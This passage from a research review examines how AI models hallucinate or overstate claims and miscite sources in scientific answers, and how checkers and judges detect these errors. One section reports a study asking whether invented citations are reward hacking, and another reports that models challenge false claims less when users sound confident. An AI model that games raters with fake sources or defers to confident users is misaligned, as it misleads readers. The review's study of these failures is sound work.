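Agents that summarized a single document made errors in 0.9% to 14.9% of their outputs, while the component that merged several documents made errors in 62.0%. But these components ran on different models. The search service Tavily produced the merged summaries, and GPT-5 nano wrote the MS-Agent summaries, which had the 0.9% rate. Even when both summarized single pages, TrajectoryKit's small model, gpt-oss-20b, had an error rate about 16 times that of GPT-5 nano.

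TrajectoryKit allows a fairer comparison because all its agents use gpt-oss-20b. That model's error rate was 14.9% for summarizing one page, 50.0% for writing notes from several sources and 92.5% for assembling the report. Merging sources therefore seems to make errors more likely, although the tasks also differ in other ways, such as how much text the agent receives. Giving one model the same question with one, three and ten documents would isolate the effect of merging.

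The model also seems to influence the kind of error. In AI-Q, GPT-5.2 assembles the report from notes by a much smaller model, Nemotron Nano 30B. Hallucinations made up 31% of GPT-5.2's errors and 79% of Nemotron's, or roughly 10% and 56% of their sampled sentences. In TrajectoryKit, hallucinations were the main error at every stage. Hirsch and colleagues think the model's capability explains these patterns better than its place in the chain, but they did not test this by swapping models between roles.

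### Where the errors in a finished report begin

To find where an error in the final report came from, the researchers first test whether the agent that wrote the sentence introduced the error. If so, the search ends. Otherwise they follow the supporting passages back to the agent that wrote them and repeat the test.

By this method, 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's reports began with the orchestrator and 14.8% with the note-writing agents. The orchestrator's share was 52.6% in MS-Agent and 100% in TrajectoryKit. AI-Q's note-writing agents made errors more than twice as often as its orchestrator, but many of their notes never reached the report.

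The method also tends to attribute errors to agents late in the chain, because it works backward and stops at the first error it finds. If a note-writing agent invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the method attributes the whole failure to the orchestrator. A perfect orchestrator therefore would not necessarily eliminate 84.7% of the errors.

Hallucinations accounted for about 31% of the final errors in AI-Q, 11% in MS-Agent and 95% in TrajectoryKit, which often attached an invented statistic to a real source. Most of the errors in AI-Q and MS-Agent were faulty or missing citations. For example, MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes, which readers can't open.

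In one AI-Q report, Tavily's summary of pages about the US Space Force included a commitment to share tracking data that none of the pages mentioned. The next agent repeated the commitment and cited two real articles, and the orchestrator put it in the report. In another case, an agent invented a procedure for Google's cloud software, including commands. The orchestrator condensed this into general advice and kept the link to Google's documentation, which made the invention vaguer and harder to notice.

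Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 tasks. In one, they replaced the research notes with extracts from the cited pages. In the other, they told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. They measured citation recall (the share of sentences needing a citation that have citations supporting them) and citation precision (the share of citations that are relevant to their sentence).

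| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |
| Instruction about citations | 69.6% | 91.0% |

The paper reports a 5% gain in recall, meaning five percentage points. Each recall figure has a standard error of three to four points, so the gain could be due to chance. The evidence that the instruction changed the orchestrator's behavior is stronger, because uncited sentences fell from 48% to 13% of its errors. Citation errors as a whole fell only from 70% to 60%, so other citation faults made up a larger share of the errors.

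Graduate students classified 50 sentences from AI-Q to check the judge. The judge's label matched the students' final decision in 76% of cases, with a kappa of 0.62, compared with 0.71 between the students themselves. The judge is accurate enough to support the large differences between agents, but not small ones.

### The abstract or the full text

A model that can't get past a paywall may have only the abstract. In May 2026, Thelwall studied whether this could make models overconfident. GPT-OSS 120B read about 34,000 articles from eight journals and rated, from 1 to 10, the strength of the main claim in the abstract, discussion and conclusion.

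On average, claims were usually rated weakest in the discussion. They were rated strongest in the abstract in some journals, including *Healthcare* and *Molecules*, and in the conclusion in others. Humanities and social science journals had the weakest claims overall. Thelwall infers that a model relying on abstracts may express findings with too much certainty, and calls this a weak form of hallucination.

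The study doesn't test that inference, because no model answered questions about the papers. GPT-OSS 120B was also given the whole article when it rated each section. A model with the full text would have the cautious discussion, but also the conclusion, which sometimes made the strongest claim. The study excluded more than half of the articles because they lacked a complete set of ratings, often because they had no separate discussion or conclusion. About 14,000 articles remained.

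*Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) provides more direct evidence that an abstract's wording affects models. It tested them on pairs of medical trial abstracts, one with spin and one without. Spin is wording that makes a treatment look better than the results justify, and it raised the models' estimates of the benefit more than it raised those of human experts. A model that has only a spun abstract is therefore likely to overrate the treatment. To learn whether the full text would correct this, researchers would have to ask a model about the same papers with and without the full text.

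### Long answers and short ones

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o to write biographies of 183 people from memory and changed only the requested length. The share of correct claims fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

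The number of false claims rises faster than the error rate because a longer answer also contains more claims. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, a 500-word biography has almost nine times as many false claims as a 100-word one (5 × 9.5 / 5.5 ≈ 8.6).

The researchers tested three possible causes. To test whether early errors lead to later ones, they altered a fact in the opening sentence, such as Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had the model continue. In the rest of the biography, 91.2% of claims were correct, compared with 90.8% after the original opening. To test whether a long preceding text causes errors, they varied the length of an "early life" section and asked for a 200-word career section after it. Accuracy in the career section barely changed, from 92.5% after 100 words to 92.3% after about 400.

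The remaining explanation was that the model runs out of facts it knows well. The researchers compared answers with 400 words on one part of a person's life to answers with 200 words on each of two parts. The answers covering two parts were 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points more accurate. This supports the explanation, since the model needed fewer facts about each part.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, mostly on biographies. A model usually knows much less about a single research paper than about a famous person, so a long answer from memory about one paper could lose accuracy faster. The explanation shouldn't apply to summaries of a paper the user supplies, because the model can draw on the text. The experiment also casts some doubt on Fan and colleagues' suggestion that hallucinations increase in later turns because models build on earlier mistakes, although a conversation differs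 from a single answer.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers from a Mistral model tended to be longer than correct ones, and proposed that early errors lead to more errors. But the finding is a correlation, and hard questions could produce answers that are both longer and wrong.

Asking for brevity can also make models worse at resisting misinformation. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) used *Phare*, a benchmark from the AI testing company Giskard, to test 17 models with neutral instructions and with instructions to be concise. Eleven of the models did significantly worse when told to be concise, by up to 20%. One test question, based on a satirical story, was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. One misleading answer named Italy and described a secret agreement between the Italian and French governments.

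Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that a short answer leaves no room to explain why the premise is false. They did not test this, but it would account for the apparent conflict with the biographies. A model can keep a biography short by leaving out doubtful facts, but when it answers a misleading question briefly, it may leave out the correction. If a user asks for a few words on why Marlow and Tan chose wrist monitors, the model has little room to say that the nurses kept diaries instead. Strict format rules seem to have had a similar effect when GPT-5.2 answered questions about missing charts.

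### Requests for citations and recent work

Asking models for citations can lead them to invent more of them. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) compared a request for citations with a prompt that didn't mention them. Naboulsi put 900 questions about US court cases, science and medicine to 12 versions of open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Three were base models, which have had only pretraining. The other nine were also trained to follow instructions and were more like the models in chatbots.

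For the models with further training, the table shows the estimated share of answers with at least one invented reference.

| Prompt | Answers with an invented reference |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 34% |
| Asks for a long answer without mentioning citations | 45% |
| Asks for at least two academic citations | 74% |

Asking for citations had a much larger effect than asking for length. However, the last figure was only 57% before Naboulsi rechecked some references that database checks had wrongly marked as real. The rates are higher than they would be for ordinary questions, because a third of the questions had no correct reference by design and some others concerned obscure works.

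Part of the increase occurs because an answer with two references has more chances to include an invented one than an answer with one. Naboulsi adjusted for the number of references in a second analysis of 15 models, which compared the request's effect on base models with its effect on models with further training. The odds ratio for that comparison fell from 6.75 to 2.28, so the number of references explains much, but not all, of the effect.

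Naboulsi considered whether invented references are a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well on a stand-in for the real goal. Raters who don't check references may reward answers that only look well sourced. Naboulsi's answer was "possibly, but not proven". Naboulsi had predicted that further training would increase invention most for obscure but real works, but it did not. Most of the increase also appeared after the models learned to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences. Following the instruction to cite could be enough to produce the same results.

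When another prompt told the models that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, the share of answers with any citation fell from 68% under the neutral prompt to 32% across all 12 models. This drop doesn't show whether the remaining references were more accurate.

Models are more likely to invent references when asked for recent work. Naser found that all ten models failed more often on recent papers than on foundational ones, by 12 to 24 percentage points. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) gave four models 144 academic questions under five sets of instructions. For the two strongest models, the table shows the share of references that the researchers' program could match to a real work.

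| Instructions | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Five references | 38.1% | 23.5% |
| Five references from a fixed range of years | 11.9% | 1.9% |
| Eight references in a survey of the field | 47.5% | 20.3% |
| Five references, without claiming access to training documents | 34.9% | 17.5% |
| All three constraints, with eight references | 10.6% | 0.5% |

The limit on publication years caused most of the increase in errors. The models almost always obeyed it, with at most 2.7% of references falling outside the range, but most of the references that complied could not be matched to a real work. A user who checked only the years and the format would notice nothing wrong. Asking Claude for more references did not by itself lower the share it got right.

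All the date ranges ended in 2025, and half covered about five years or less, so the test can't separate the effect of a strict rule from the effect of asking for recent papers, which models have less information about. Testing a narrow range in the 1990s would help separate the two effects. Both this study and Naboulsi's tested models answering from memory, so their results may not hold for products that search the web.

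### Confident users and professional-looking text

The user's tone can also affect the answer. Le Jeune and colleagues phrased false or controversial claims as doubtful questions or as firm beliefs. Confident wording significantly reduced how often 10 of the 17 models challenged the claim, by up to 15%. A user who writes "Marlow and Tan proved that amber glasses work" may therefore be less likely to get a correction than one who asks whether they did.

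How legitimate a source looks may also affect the error rate. In a study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Omar and colleagues gave models false medical claims in several kinds of text. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the models accepted about 32% of the false claims overall, almost 47% of those in hospital discharge notes and 9% of those in Reddit posts. Reuters reports that 20 models were tested, but *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from Mount Sinai, the lead researchers' institution, reports nine.

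In one discharge note, the researchers inserted advice to drink cold milk for bleeding caused by an inflamed esophagus, and several models accepted it. Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, said that these models respond more to how a claim is written than to whether it is correct. Comparing the discharge notes with Reddit posts doesn't fully establish this, because the false claims differed as well as the format. Doctors invented the advice in the notes, whereas the posts contained common health myths, which may have been debunked many times in the models' training data. Using the same false claims in both formats would test this better.

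Research papers look at least as authoritative as hospital notes. If Klang is right, a model might therefore repeat an error or exaggeration from a paper more readily than the same claim from a blog post.

### Which explanations have been tested

For each task, the table lists the most common error, or the one most specific to that task, and its likely cause. "Tested" means that researchers varied the suspected cause itself.

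| Task | Typical error | Likely mechanism | Evidence for the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| References from memory | Invented references or details | The model meets the request without knowing the papers | Conjecture, though experiments show that asking for citations raises the rate |
| Answer with web search | Real source, unsupported description | The model gets fragments instead of the full paper | Conjecture, though search clearly lowered the error rate of two models |
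| Summary of a supplied paper | Overstatement | Exaggerated training texts, or raters who prefer confident answers | Conjecture |
| Answer from an abstract | Overstatement | The model adopts the abstract's confidence | Partly tested with spun abstracts, but not against full papers |
| Report by a chain of agents | Citation errors with stronger models, hallucinations with weaker ones | Merging many documents, and limited model capability | Observational |
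| Long answer from memory | False added details | The model runs out of facts it knows well | Tested on GPT-4o with biographies |
| Brief answer to a misleading question | Acceptance of a false premise | There is no room for a correction | Conjecture, though experiments show that brevity does harm |

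## Checking whether a cited paper exists and supports the claim

To check a cited claim, a person or a program has to find the cited work and compare the claim with its text. Suppose an answer contains the sentence "Nurses who wore amber lenses slept 24 minutes longer a day, according to wrist monitors (Marlow and Tan, 2023)", and its reference list gives the right title. The check takes five steps:

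1. Find the work. A title search leads to Marlow and Tan's paper.
2. Compare the details. The title and authors match, but the paper appeared in 2024.
3. Split the sentence into atomic claims. One is that the nurses slept 24 minutes longer, and the other is that wrist monitors measured their sleep.
4. Retrieve the relevant passages. The abstract covers the 24 minutes, and the methods section covers the measurement.
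5. Judge support. The abstract supports the 24 minutes, but the methods section describes diaries, so the sentence fails.

Most reference checkers stop after the second step and would never reach the wrist monitors.

Researchers disagree about whether a reference with the wrong year counts as invented. Naboulsi treats a real work with the wrong year or venue as real, but a real title with another paper's authors as invented. In their check of conference papers, Sakai and colleagues called a reference invented if they found no such work, or if they found a similar one but at least two key details matched no reliable source. The reference to Marlow and Tan (2023) would count as real under both rules. It would probably fail under Fan and colleagues' rule, because they told their judge that every detail must match.

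### Five reference checkers

In July 2026, Badalova and Mayr compared five tools that check whether references exist. *CheckIfExist* (2026) looks up each reference in Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, three large scholarly databases, and compares the title, authors, journal, year and DOI. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) runs offline on a laptop in seconds, using local copies of arXiv and two computer science databases. Hallucinator searches about ten databases, including PubMed. HalRef looks for agreement among four databases, and RefChecker has a language model search the web for any reference that looks suspicious.

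The test used 104 references from three documents. Badalova and Mayr had checked them by hand and found problems in 33, including wrong titles, mismatched authors and DOIs that did not resolve.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Real references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

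RefChecker missed only one problem reference but flagged half of the real ones. HalRef flagged 73% of the problem references and 75% of the real ones, so its flags did not help separate the two in this test. HalRef is designed for PDFs laid out like ACL papers, which may have worsened its results. All these rates are rough because 26 of the 33 problem references came from one document.

Badalova and Mayr attribute many of the errors to misread references in PDFs and to gaps in the databases. If a tool misreads a title, it searches for a work that doesn't exist and finds no match. It also finds no match if it reads the title correctly but its databases don't include the journal.

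These gaps can make database checks unreliable. In Naboulsi's study, checks against five databases agreed with a person's labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample. Naboulsi therefore had a model search the web for every citation that the databases had not confirmed. But when its searches worked poorly, the model called real works invented, so Naboulsi treats the rates of invented citations from those periods as upper bounds.

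Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) also followed a database lookup with a web search in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*. Two experts reviewed 200 of the final labels and agreed with 93% of them. The two samples differ, so the gap between 46% and 93% doesn't measure the benefit of the web search. But a failed database lookup is clearly a reason to search further, since it doesn't prove that the paper is fake.

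### When most flags are false alarms

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) is a much larger test, with 2,526 references, mostly to machine-learning papers. It covers 14 kinds of error, from invented DOIs to titles that differ from a real one by a word or two.

Checking only whether a DOI works caught 22% of the faulty references. It also misses invented references that use a real DOI from another paper, which were common in Linardon and colleagues' test.

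The table shows results for some of the other checkers on the benchmark's main public set. "From memory" means a model judged each reference without looking anything up. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that 2% of references are faulty, a rate Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference.

| Checker | Faulty references caught | Real references wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
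|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 48% | 5% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, from memory | 91% | 15% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 84% | 41% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 97% | 48% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, from memory | 91% | 70% | 3% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% | 35% |

In a realistic set of references, Opus 4.7 would catch most of the faulty ones, but most of its flags would be wrong. Of 1,000 references, 20 would be faulty, and it would flag 18 of them along with 151 of the 980 real ones, so only one flag in nine would be correct. If 0.39% of references were faulty, as Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv, about one flag in 44 would be correct. A flag can lead to an accusation against a named author, so Kim and colleagues recommend that a person review every flag.

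Database lookups helped GPT-5.1 catch more faulty references, but it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, and real papers are often missing from one database or another. It is better to flag a reference only when several databases lack it or its details conflict with a record. The two-stage system in the last row avoids most false alarms by using a rule-based program, bibtex-updater, for the clear cases and a model only for the uncertain ones. However, Kim and colleagues developed that program alongside the benchmark, and they present its results as an upper bound.

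Recent papers cause more false alarms. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of real papers from 2021 to 2023, but 76% of those from 2024 and 2025, many of which appeared after its training data ended. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, which have later training data, showed no such increase. Databases are also slow to add new papers, so looking papers up may not solve this. Checking also matters more for recent work, because Naser found that models invent more references when users ask for it.

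Swapped authors and slightly wrong titles were the hardest errors for almost every model to catch. Wrong authors are also common in practice, as Topaz and colleagues found with biomedical references.

A conference also can't assume that a checker's published error rate will stay the same. Opus 4.7, used through the same online service both times, wrongly flagged 7% of the real references in May and 15% in September. In a smaller test of four models, rewording the instructions changed the rate by 10 to 37 percentage points.

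### Reading the source

The judge that Fan and colleagues built for HALLUHARD goes on to check whether the source supports the claim. It works in four stages:

1. A model extracts the atomic claims that come with a citation.
2. A second model writes a search query and receives five results from Google. It typically opens up to two web pages and one PDF, and it can search up to five times if it needs more evidence.
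3. The program cuts the retrieved texts into blocks. It then uses embeddings to select the blocks most relevant to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.
4. GPT-5-mini compares the claim with these passages and gives separate verdicts on the reference and the content. A claim with only partial support fails. If the model can't decide, another model with its own web search takes over.

To check the sentence about amber lenses, the judge would have to open the PDF and select the paragraph about diaries. An earlier method, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), also splits an answer into claims and searches Google, but it reads only the snippets in the search results, so it can't find that paragraph. A snippet from Marlow and Tan's abstract wouldn't include anything about diaries or monitors.

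Missing context can also make SAFE reject accurate claims. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, an answer cited a review of leptoquarks (hypothetical particles) for their effect on a rare particle decay. SAFE rejected the claim because the snippets showed only that the review was about leptoquarks in general. The newer judge used the full text and found the passage that supported the claim. Missing context explained about half of the cases in which the newer judge was right about content and SAFE was wrong. In the rest, the two differed in how strictly they interpreted the claim.

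The table shows how often each method agreed with the final labels of two postgraduates.

| Comparison | Reference | Content |
|---|---|---|
| The two postgraduates with each other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HALLUHARD's judge | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

These figures come from about 120 claims in ten answers, and the judge's lead over SAFE is about seven claims. If the claims were independent, the margin of error on 87.9% would be about six percentage points either way. The real uncertainty is larger because claims from the same answer often cite the same sources. In a separate check of 100 legal claims, one person reviewed the judge's verdicts on content and agreed with 86% of them. Seeing the verdicts first may have raised the agreement.

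In one case where it was too strict, the judge rejected a summary of a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck because the answer added sample questions for physics teachers that were not in the book. The postgraduates accepted the summary, although partial support isn't enough under the judge's instructions. For an answer about a legal case over the product name "Fish-Fri", the judge accepted a claim that turned the court's reasoning into a general rule about puns. The human reviewer rejected the claim as broader than the ruling.

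The limit of 1,500 words also makes it hard to confirm that a reason was invented, because a checker has to read the whole paper to do that. The judge would probably be correct in marking the body-clock explanation as unsupported, but it would do the same if the explanation appeared in a passage it had not selected.

### What a judge's errors do to a hallucination rate

A judge that is wrong 12% of the time doesn't simply add 12 points of uncertainty to every result. Let s be the share of unsupported claims that it flags, and f the share of supported claims that it flags by mistake. Then:

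measured rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

Fan and colleagues report only overall agreement, so s and f are unknown. If the judge is wrong about 12.1% of claims of each kind, s is 0.879 and f is 0.121. The content failure rate for Claude Opus 4.5 with search, measured at 29.5%, would then be about 23%. The rate for GPT-5.2-thinking with search would hardly change from the measured 51.6%, and the rate for Opus without search would rise from 83.9% to 95%.

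Judging errors like these move every measured rate toward the middle, which makes models look more alike than they are. In this example, correcting them would widen the gap between Opus and GPT with search from 22 points to 29. A model that made no unsupported claims would still have a measured rate of 12%, or 18% if SAFE were the judge, so as models improve, the judge's mistakes will make up a growing share of their measured errors.

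The correction depends on the judge's false alarms and misses being balanced. If all the errors were false alarms, the true rate for Opus with search would be about 17%, and if they were all misses, it would be about 42%. Researchers could narrow this range by reporting the two kinds of error separately. The calculation would still depend on the postgraduates' labels being correct, and the postgraduates disagreed with each other on 7.5% of the claims.

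### Planted errors and real ones

To test detectors on more than a few hundred claims, researchers need many errors with reliable labels, and one way to get them is to plant them. In *SciHallu*, Hossain, Ray Choudhury and Alhoori (2025) took paragraphs from 2,377 papers published between 2018 and 2021 and had GPT-4o-mini alter single words or phrases, whole sentences, or the general sense. The model also made harmless edits to some paragraphs for comparison. A second model and three human reviewers then filtered the results, leaving 62,596 paragraphs.

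Hossain and colleagues asked six open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters whether each paragraph contained a hallucination. Accuracy ranged from 43% for Llama 2 to 82% for Phi-4. Flagging every paragraph would have scored 73%, because that share contained a planted error, and only Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B did better. A DeepSeek model caught more than 90% of the errors but accepted only 7% of the harmless paragraphs. When the models also had to name the type of error, none identified more than 2.3% of the altered words and phrases. Changing "diaries" to "wrist monitors" in a sentence about Marlow and Tan's trial would be an alteration of this kind.

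Sinha, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)*, used errors that models made on their own. Annotators wrote 900 questions in nine languages about award-winning computational linguistics papers. Small open-weight models answered them using the paper's title and first author, and sometimes its abstract. The annotator who wrote each question then marked the answers for factual errors.

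Sinha and colleagues tested six detectors and scored them by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and acceptable answers. Guessing would score around 0.5 if the two kinds were equally common. Across all languages, the detectors scored between 0.29 and 0.46, and the best score in English was 0.50. Some of the errors came from answers in broken language, which didn't count as hallucinations under the study's definition. But even on fluent answers alone, the best overall score was 0.53.

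The way the detectors used the papers may also have lowered their scores. Sinha and colleagues split each paper into passages, compared the answer with every passage and kept the highest hallucination score. Most passages in a paper are unrelated to a given claim and can't support it, so keeping the highest score pushes the detector toward flagging everything. When the researchers supplied only the relevant section for the English questions, the F1 score rose by 0.12 for one detector, HDM2, but fell slightly for another, FAVA.

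The two studies used different detectors, languages and measures, so the lower scores on CAP don't prove that real errors are harder to detect than planted ones. Running the same detectors on both sets would be a fairer test. Still, planted errors may not resemble real ones. Hossain and colleagues generated five versions of each paragraph. For the hallucinated paragraphs, they favored versions that were fluent but least similar to the original, which may have made the errors easier to spot. They acknowledge that artificial errors are less intricate and ambiguous than natural ones.

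Kim and colleagues found that references invented by AI models usually have several faults at once, while test references made by altering real ones rarely do. The altered references may therefore be harder to catch, so a detector's score on them may not reflect how well it catches invented ones.

### Checks that need no source

Some methods check for signs of hallucination without consulting the cited work. *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) describes several that compare a model's answers. SelfCheckGPT compares repeated answers to the same question, on the theory that invented details will vary. SAC3 compares answers to different wordings of the question, and INSIDE uses the model's internal representations to measure how far answers differ in meaning. If a model's first answer attributes "Blue Light and Recovery Sleep" to Marlow and Weiss and its next two answers give other names, the attribution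 is probably a guess.

SelfCheckGPT had the best overall score of the six detectors on CAP, but that score was only 0.46. Repeating a question also takes more computation, and *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) notes that choosing a suitable way to sample the answers is hard. According to *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025), telling a model to reason step by step can hide the signals that such detectors rely on.

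Naser compared citations from ten models. When at least three models gave the same citation, accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6%. This filter is effective for well-known papers, but it would also discard many real references to obscure ones, because several models are unlikely to recall the same obscure paper.

Naser also trained a classifier to spot hallucinated citations from their text alone. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random hallucinated citation as more suspicious than a random real one, was 0.88 (chance is 0.5). It was 0.83 on citations from models that were not in the training data. The main sign of a hallucinated citation was a short author list. But many of the citations that Naser labeled hallucinated were real papers with garbled details, so the classifier may have learned to recognize incomplete author lists as much as invented papers.

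Other methods use a model's internal activations. Chen and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that take activations as input, on references from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. A separate probe for each part of a reference detected errors in that part with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.92. When they used a probe on a different part, such as the author probe on titles, the AUC fell to between 0.46 and 0.59. These activations therefore contain no single signal that a reference is wrong. All the references were on computer science topics, so the probes might also fail in other fields.

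Chen and colleagues then suppressed the neurons most closely linked to errors in titles, and the share of correct titles rose from 76% to 83%. Suppressing random neurons lowered it to 60%. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so the improvement could be due to chance.

Companies rarely give outsiders the access needed to read a model's activations. The method in *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) does not need that access because it probes a separate observer model for signs that a text contradicts its source, but it does require the source.

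Consistency checks also miss errors that a model makes every time. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) points out that all the sampled answers may agree on the same false information. Wrist monitors are common in sleep research, so a model might name them every time someone asks how Marlow and Tan measured sleep.

Overstatements and misplaced citations are even harder to catch without the source. A model can consistently write that amber glasses improve sleep in shift workers and cite Marlow and Tan, but only comparing that sentence with their paper can reveal the overstatement.

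## Measuring whether a claim is stated too strongly

Judging only whether a paper supports a claim does not measure how far the claim's wording goes beyond the evidence. Suppose a paper reports that patients who took a drug recovered sooner than those who took a placebo. One AI answer reads "the drug may help", and another reads "the drug helps". A lenient judge could accept both, because the paper does report a benefit. A stricter judge would reject the second answer, but would count it the same as an answer claiming that the drug did harm. Peters and Chin-Yee's hand coding of summaries has a similar limit, since it records only whether a conclusion is broad.

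### Certainty, scope, cause and size

A graded measure has to compare a claim with its source on at least four properties: how certain it sounds, how widely it applies, whether it describes a cause, and how large it makes the effect. A claim can be weaker than its source on one property and stronger on another. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes a paper that linked fathers' conversations with adolescents about weight to dieting and unhealthy weight control. A report of the study suggested that parents who talk to kids about their weight "could" cause eating disorders. The report sounds less certain than the paper, but it covers more people and turns an association into a possible cause. A measure of certainty alone would rate the report as more careful than the paper.

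*Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (2022) describes a four-step scale for causal wording: no relationship (0), "X is associated with Y" (1), "X might cause Y" under some condition (2), and "X causes Y" (3). In *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases* (2021), software performed worst when one text made a direct causal claim, such as "the drug helps", and the other made a conditional one, such as "the drug may help".

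Causal wording also has to fit the study's method. A randomized trial can justify "causes", but a survey usually can't, even if its authors use the word. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) compared wording with method for 185 claims about the inner workings of AI models. In 53.5% of them, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method could support. The rate was about the same in abstracts as elsewhere in the papers, so the limited space in abstracts doesn't explain it.

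### Rating certainty

*Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (Pei and Jurgens, 2021) introduced the standard automatic measure of certainty. Trained annotators rated how certain findings from news stories and abstracts sounded on a six-point scale. They also marked which aspects of each finding sounded certain or uncertain, including probability, numbers and extent (the size of a change or proportion). Pei and Jurgens then trained a small language model to predict the ratings, and its predictions had an average correlation of 0.63 with the annotators' ratings.

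Scoring the aspects separately matters because a single score combines different kinds of doubt. A journalist who writes "roughly 20 minutes" instead of "24 minutes" makes the number less certain without questioning the finding. When Pei and Jurgens compared news stories with the abstracts they covered, the news sounded less certain overall, partly because its numbers were vaguer. This contradicts the usual view that journalists remove doubt.

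The measure works less well on text by current AI models. Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, applied it to paragraphs that models wrote about scientific concepts. Llama 2 7B averaged 4.75 out of 6 and Perplexity's Sonar 4.90, with most other models in between. The scores also did not correlate with factual accuracy. When Belem and colleagues deliberately varied the certainty of texts, measures of this type still gave nearly all of them high scores, which left little room to distinguish a moderately certain claim from a very certain one.

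This is why Belem and colleagues used direct comparisons in their rewriting experiments. In effect, their judging model, GPT-5.4-mini, estimates a difference:

change in certainty = certainty of rewrite − certainty of original

The model chose from five options, from "clearly A" to "clearly B". It made each comparison twice, once in each order, and the researchers counted the pair as a tie if the two answers pointed in opposite directions. They also asked 129 people to judge 240 pairs. The model's answers matched the average human judgment better than a typical individual's did (rank correlations of 0.47 and 0.34). But people agreed with each other so little (an alpha of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement) that no single verdict deserves much trust.

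Whether people rate texts separately or compare them directly may greatly affect the results. Wührl and colleagues had people rate each text separately and found changed certainty in 60% of findings reported in news and tweets. Belem and colleagues used direct comparisons and found it in 23.9% of findings in human-written news from the same source collection. The samples differ, and tweets may be less accurate than news. But separate ratings also produce false changes whenever raters disagree, and agreement in the first study was low, with a kappa of 0.20 for certainty.

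### RIGOURATE

A rewrite can preserve the certainty of an abstract that was already exaggerated. RIGOURATE, which James and colleagues released in January 2026, instead compares claims in a paper's abstract and introduction with the evidence in its body. They built it from 872 machine-learning papers containing 10,641 claims, in four steps:

1. Eight open-weight models read each sentence of the abstract and introduction and vote on whether it is one of the authors' own claims.
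2. The models select sentences from the body that support the claim. The five models that can read images also judge the figures and tables. A majority vote decides what counts as evidence.
3. Each model scores the claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), first from the paper alone and then again with each of its peer reviews.
4. Smaller models learn to score claims from all these individual scores. For testing, the average of a claim's scores serves as its reference score.

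In the invented trial of amber glasses, step 2 would match the claim "amber lenses improve sleep" with the 24 minutes and the confidence interval. The instructions ask only for sentences that support the claim, so step 2 might miss a warning in the discussion that the nurses knew which lenses they had. Singha Roy and colleagues reduced this problem in research reports by also searching for counterevidence.

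Adding peer reviews raised the scores by only 0.028 on average. Most scores below 0.3 rose and most above 0.7 fell, which James and colleagues interpret as better calibration. Random variation would produce the same pattern, since scores that are unusually low or high the first time tend to be closer to the average the second time.

To check the scores against human judgment, two PhD-level evaluators each rated 30 claims with their evidence on a five-point scale. The automatic and human ratings agreed with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.62. That is encouraging for such a subjective task, but 30 claims is a very small sample for a dataset of more than 10,000.

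The best of the smaller models, a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained on text and images, had a correlation of 0.65 with the reference scores and an average error of 0.15. These figures measure how well it imitates the panel of eight models, so it would also learn any bias they share. The average error also limits what the scores can distinguish. In a case study, the model scored four statements about how a language model's internal representations of text change during training:

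| Wording | Score |
|---|---|
| "Our observations suggest" that a movement is "one of several dynamics" | 0.1 |
| "We find" that the representations move toward a central point | 0.2 |
| The movement is "consistent" and "clarifies" neglected regions | 0.6 |
| "We formally prove" that the representations converge | 0.85 |

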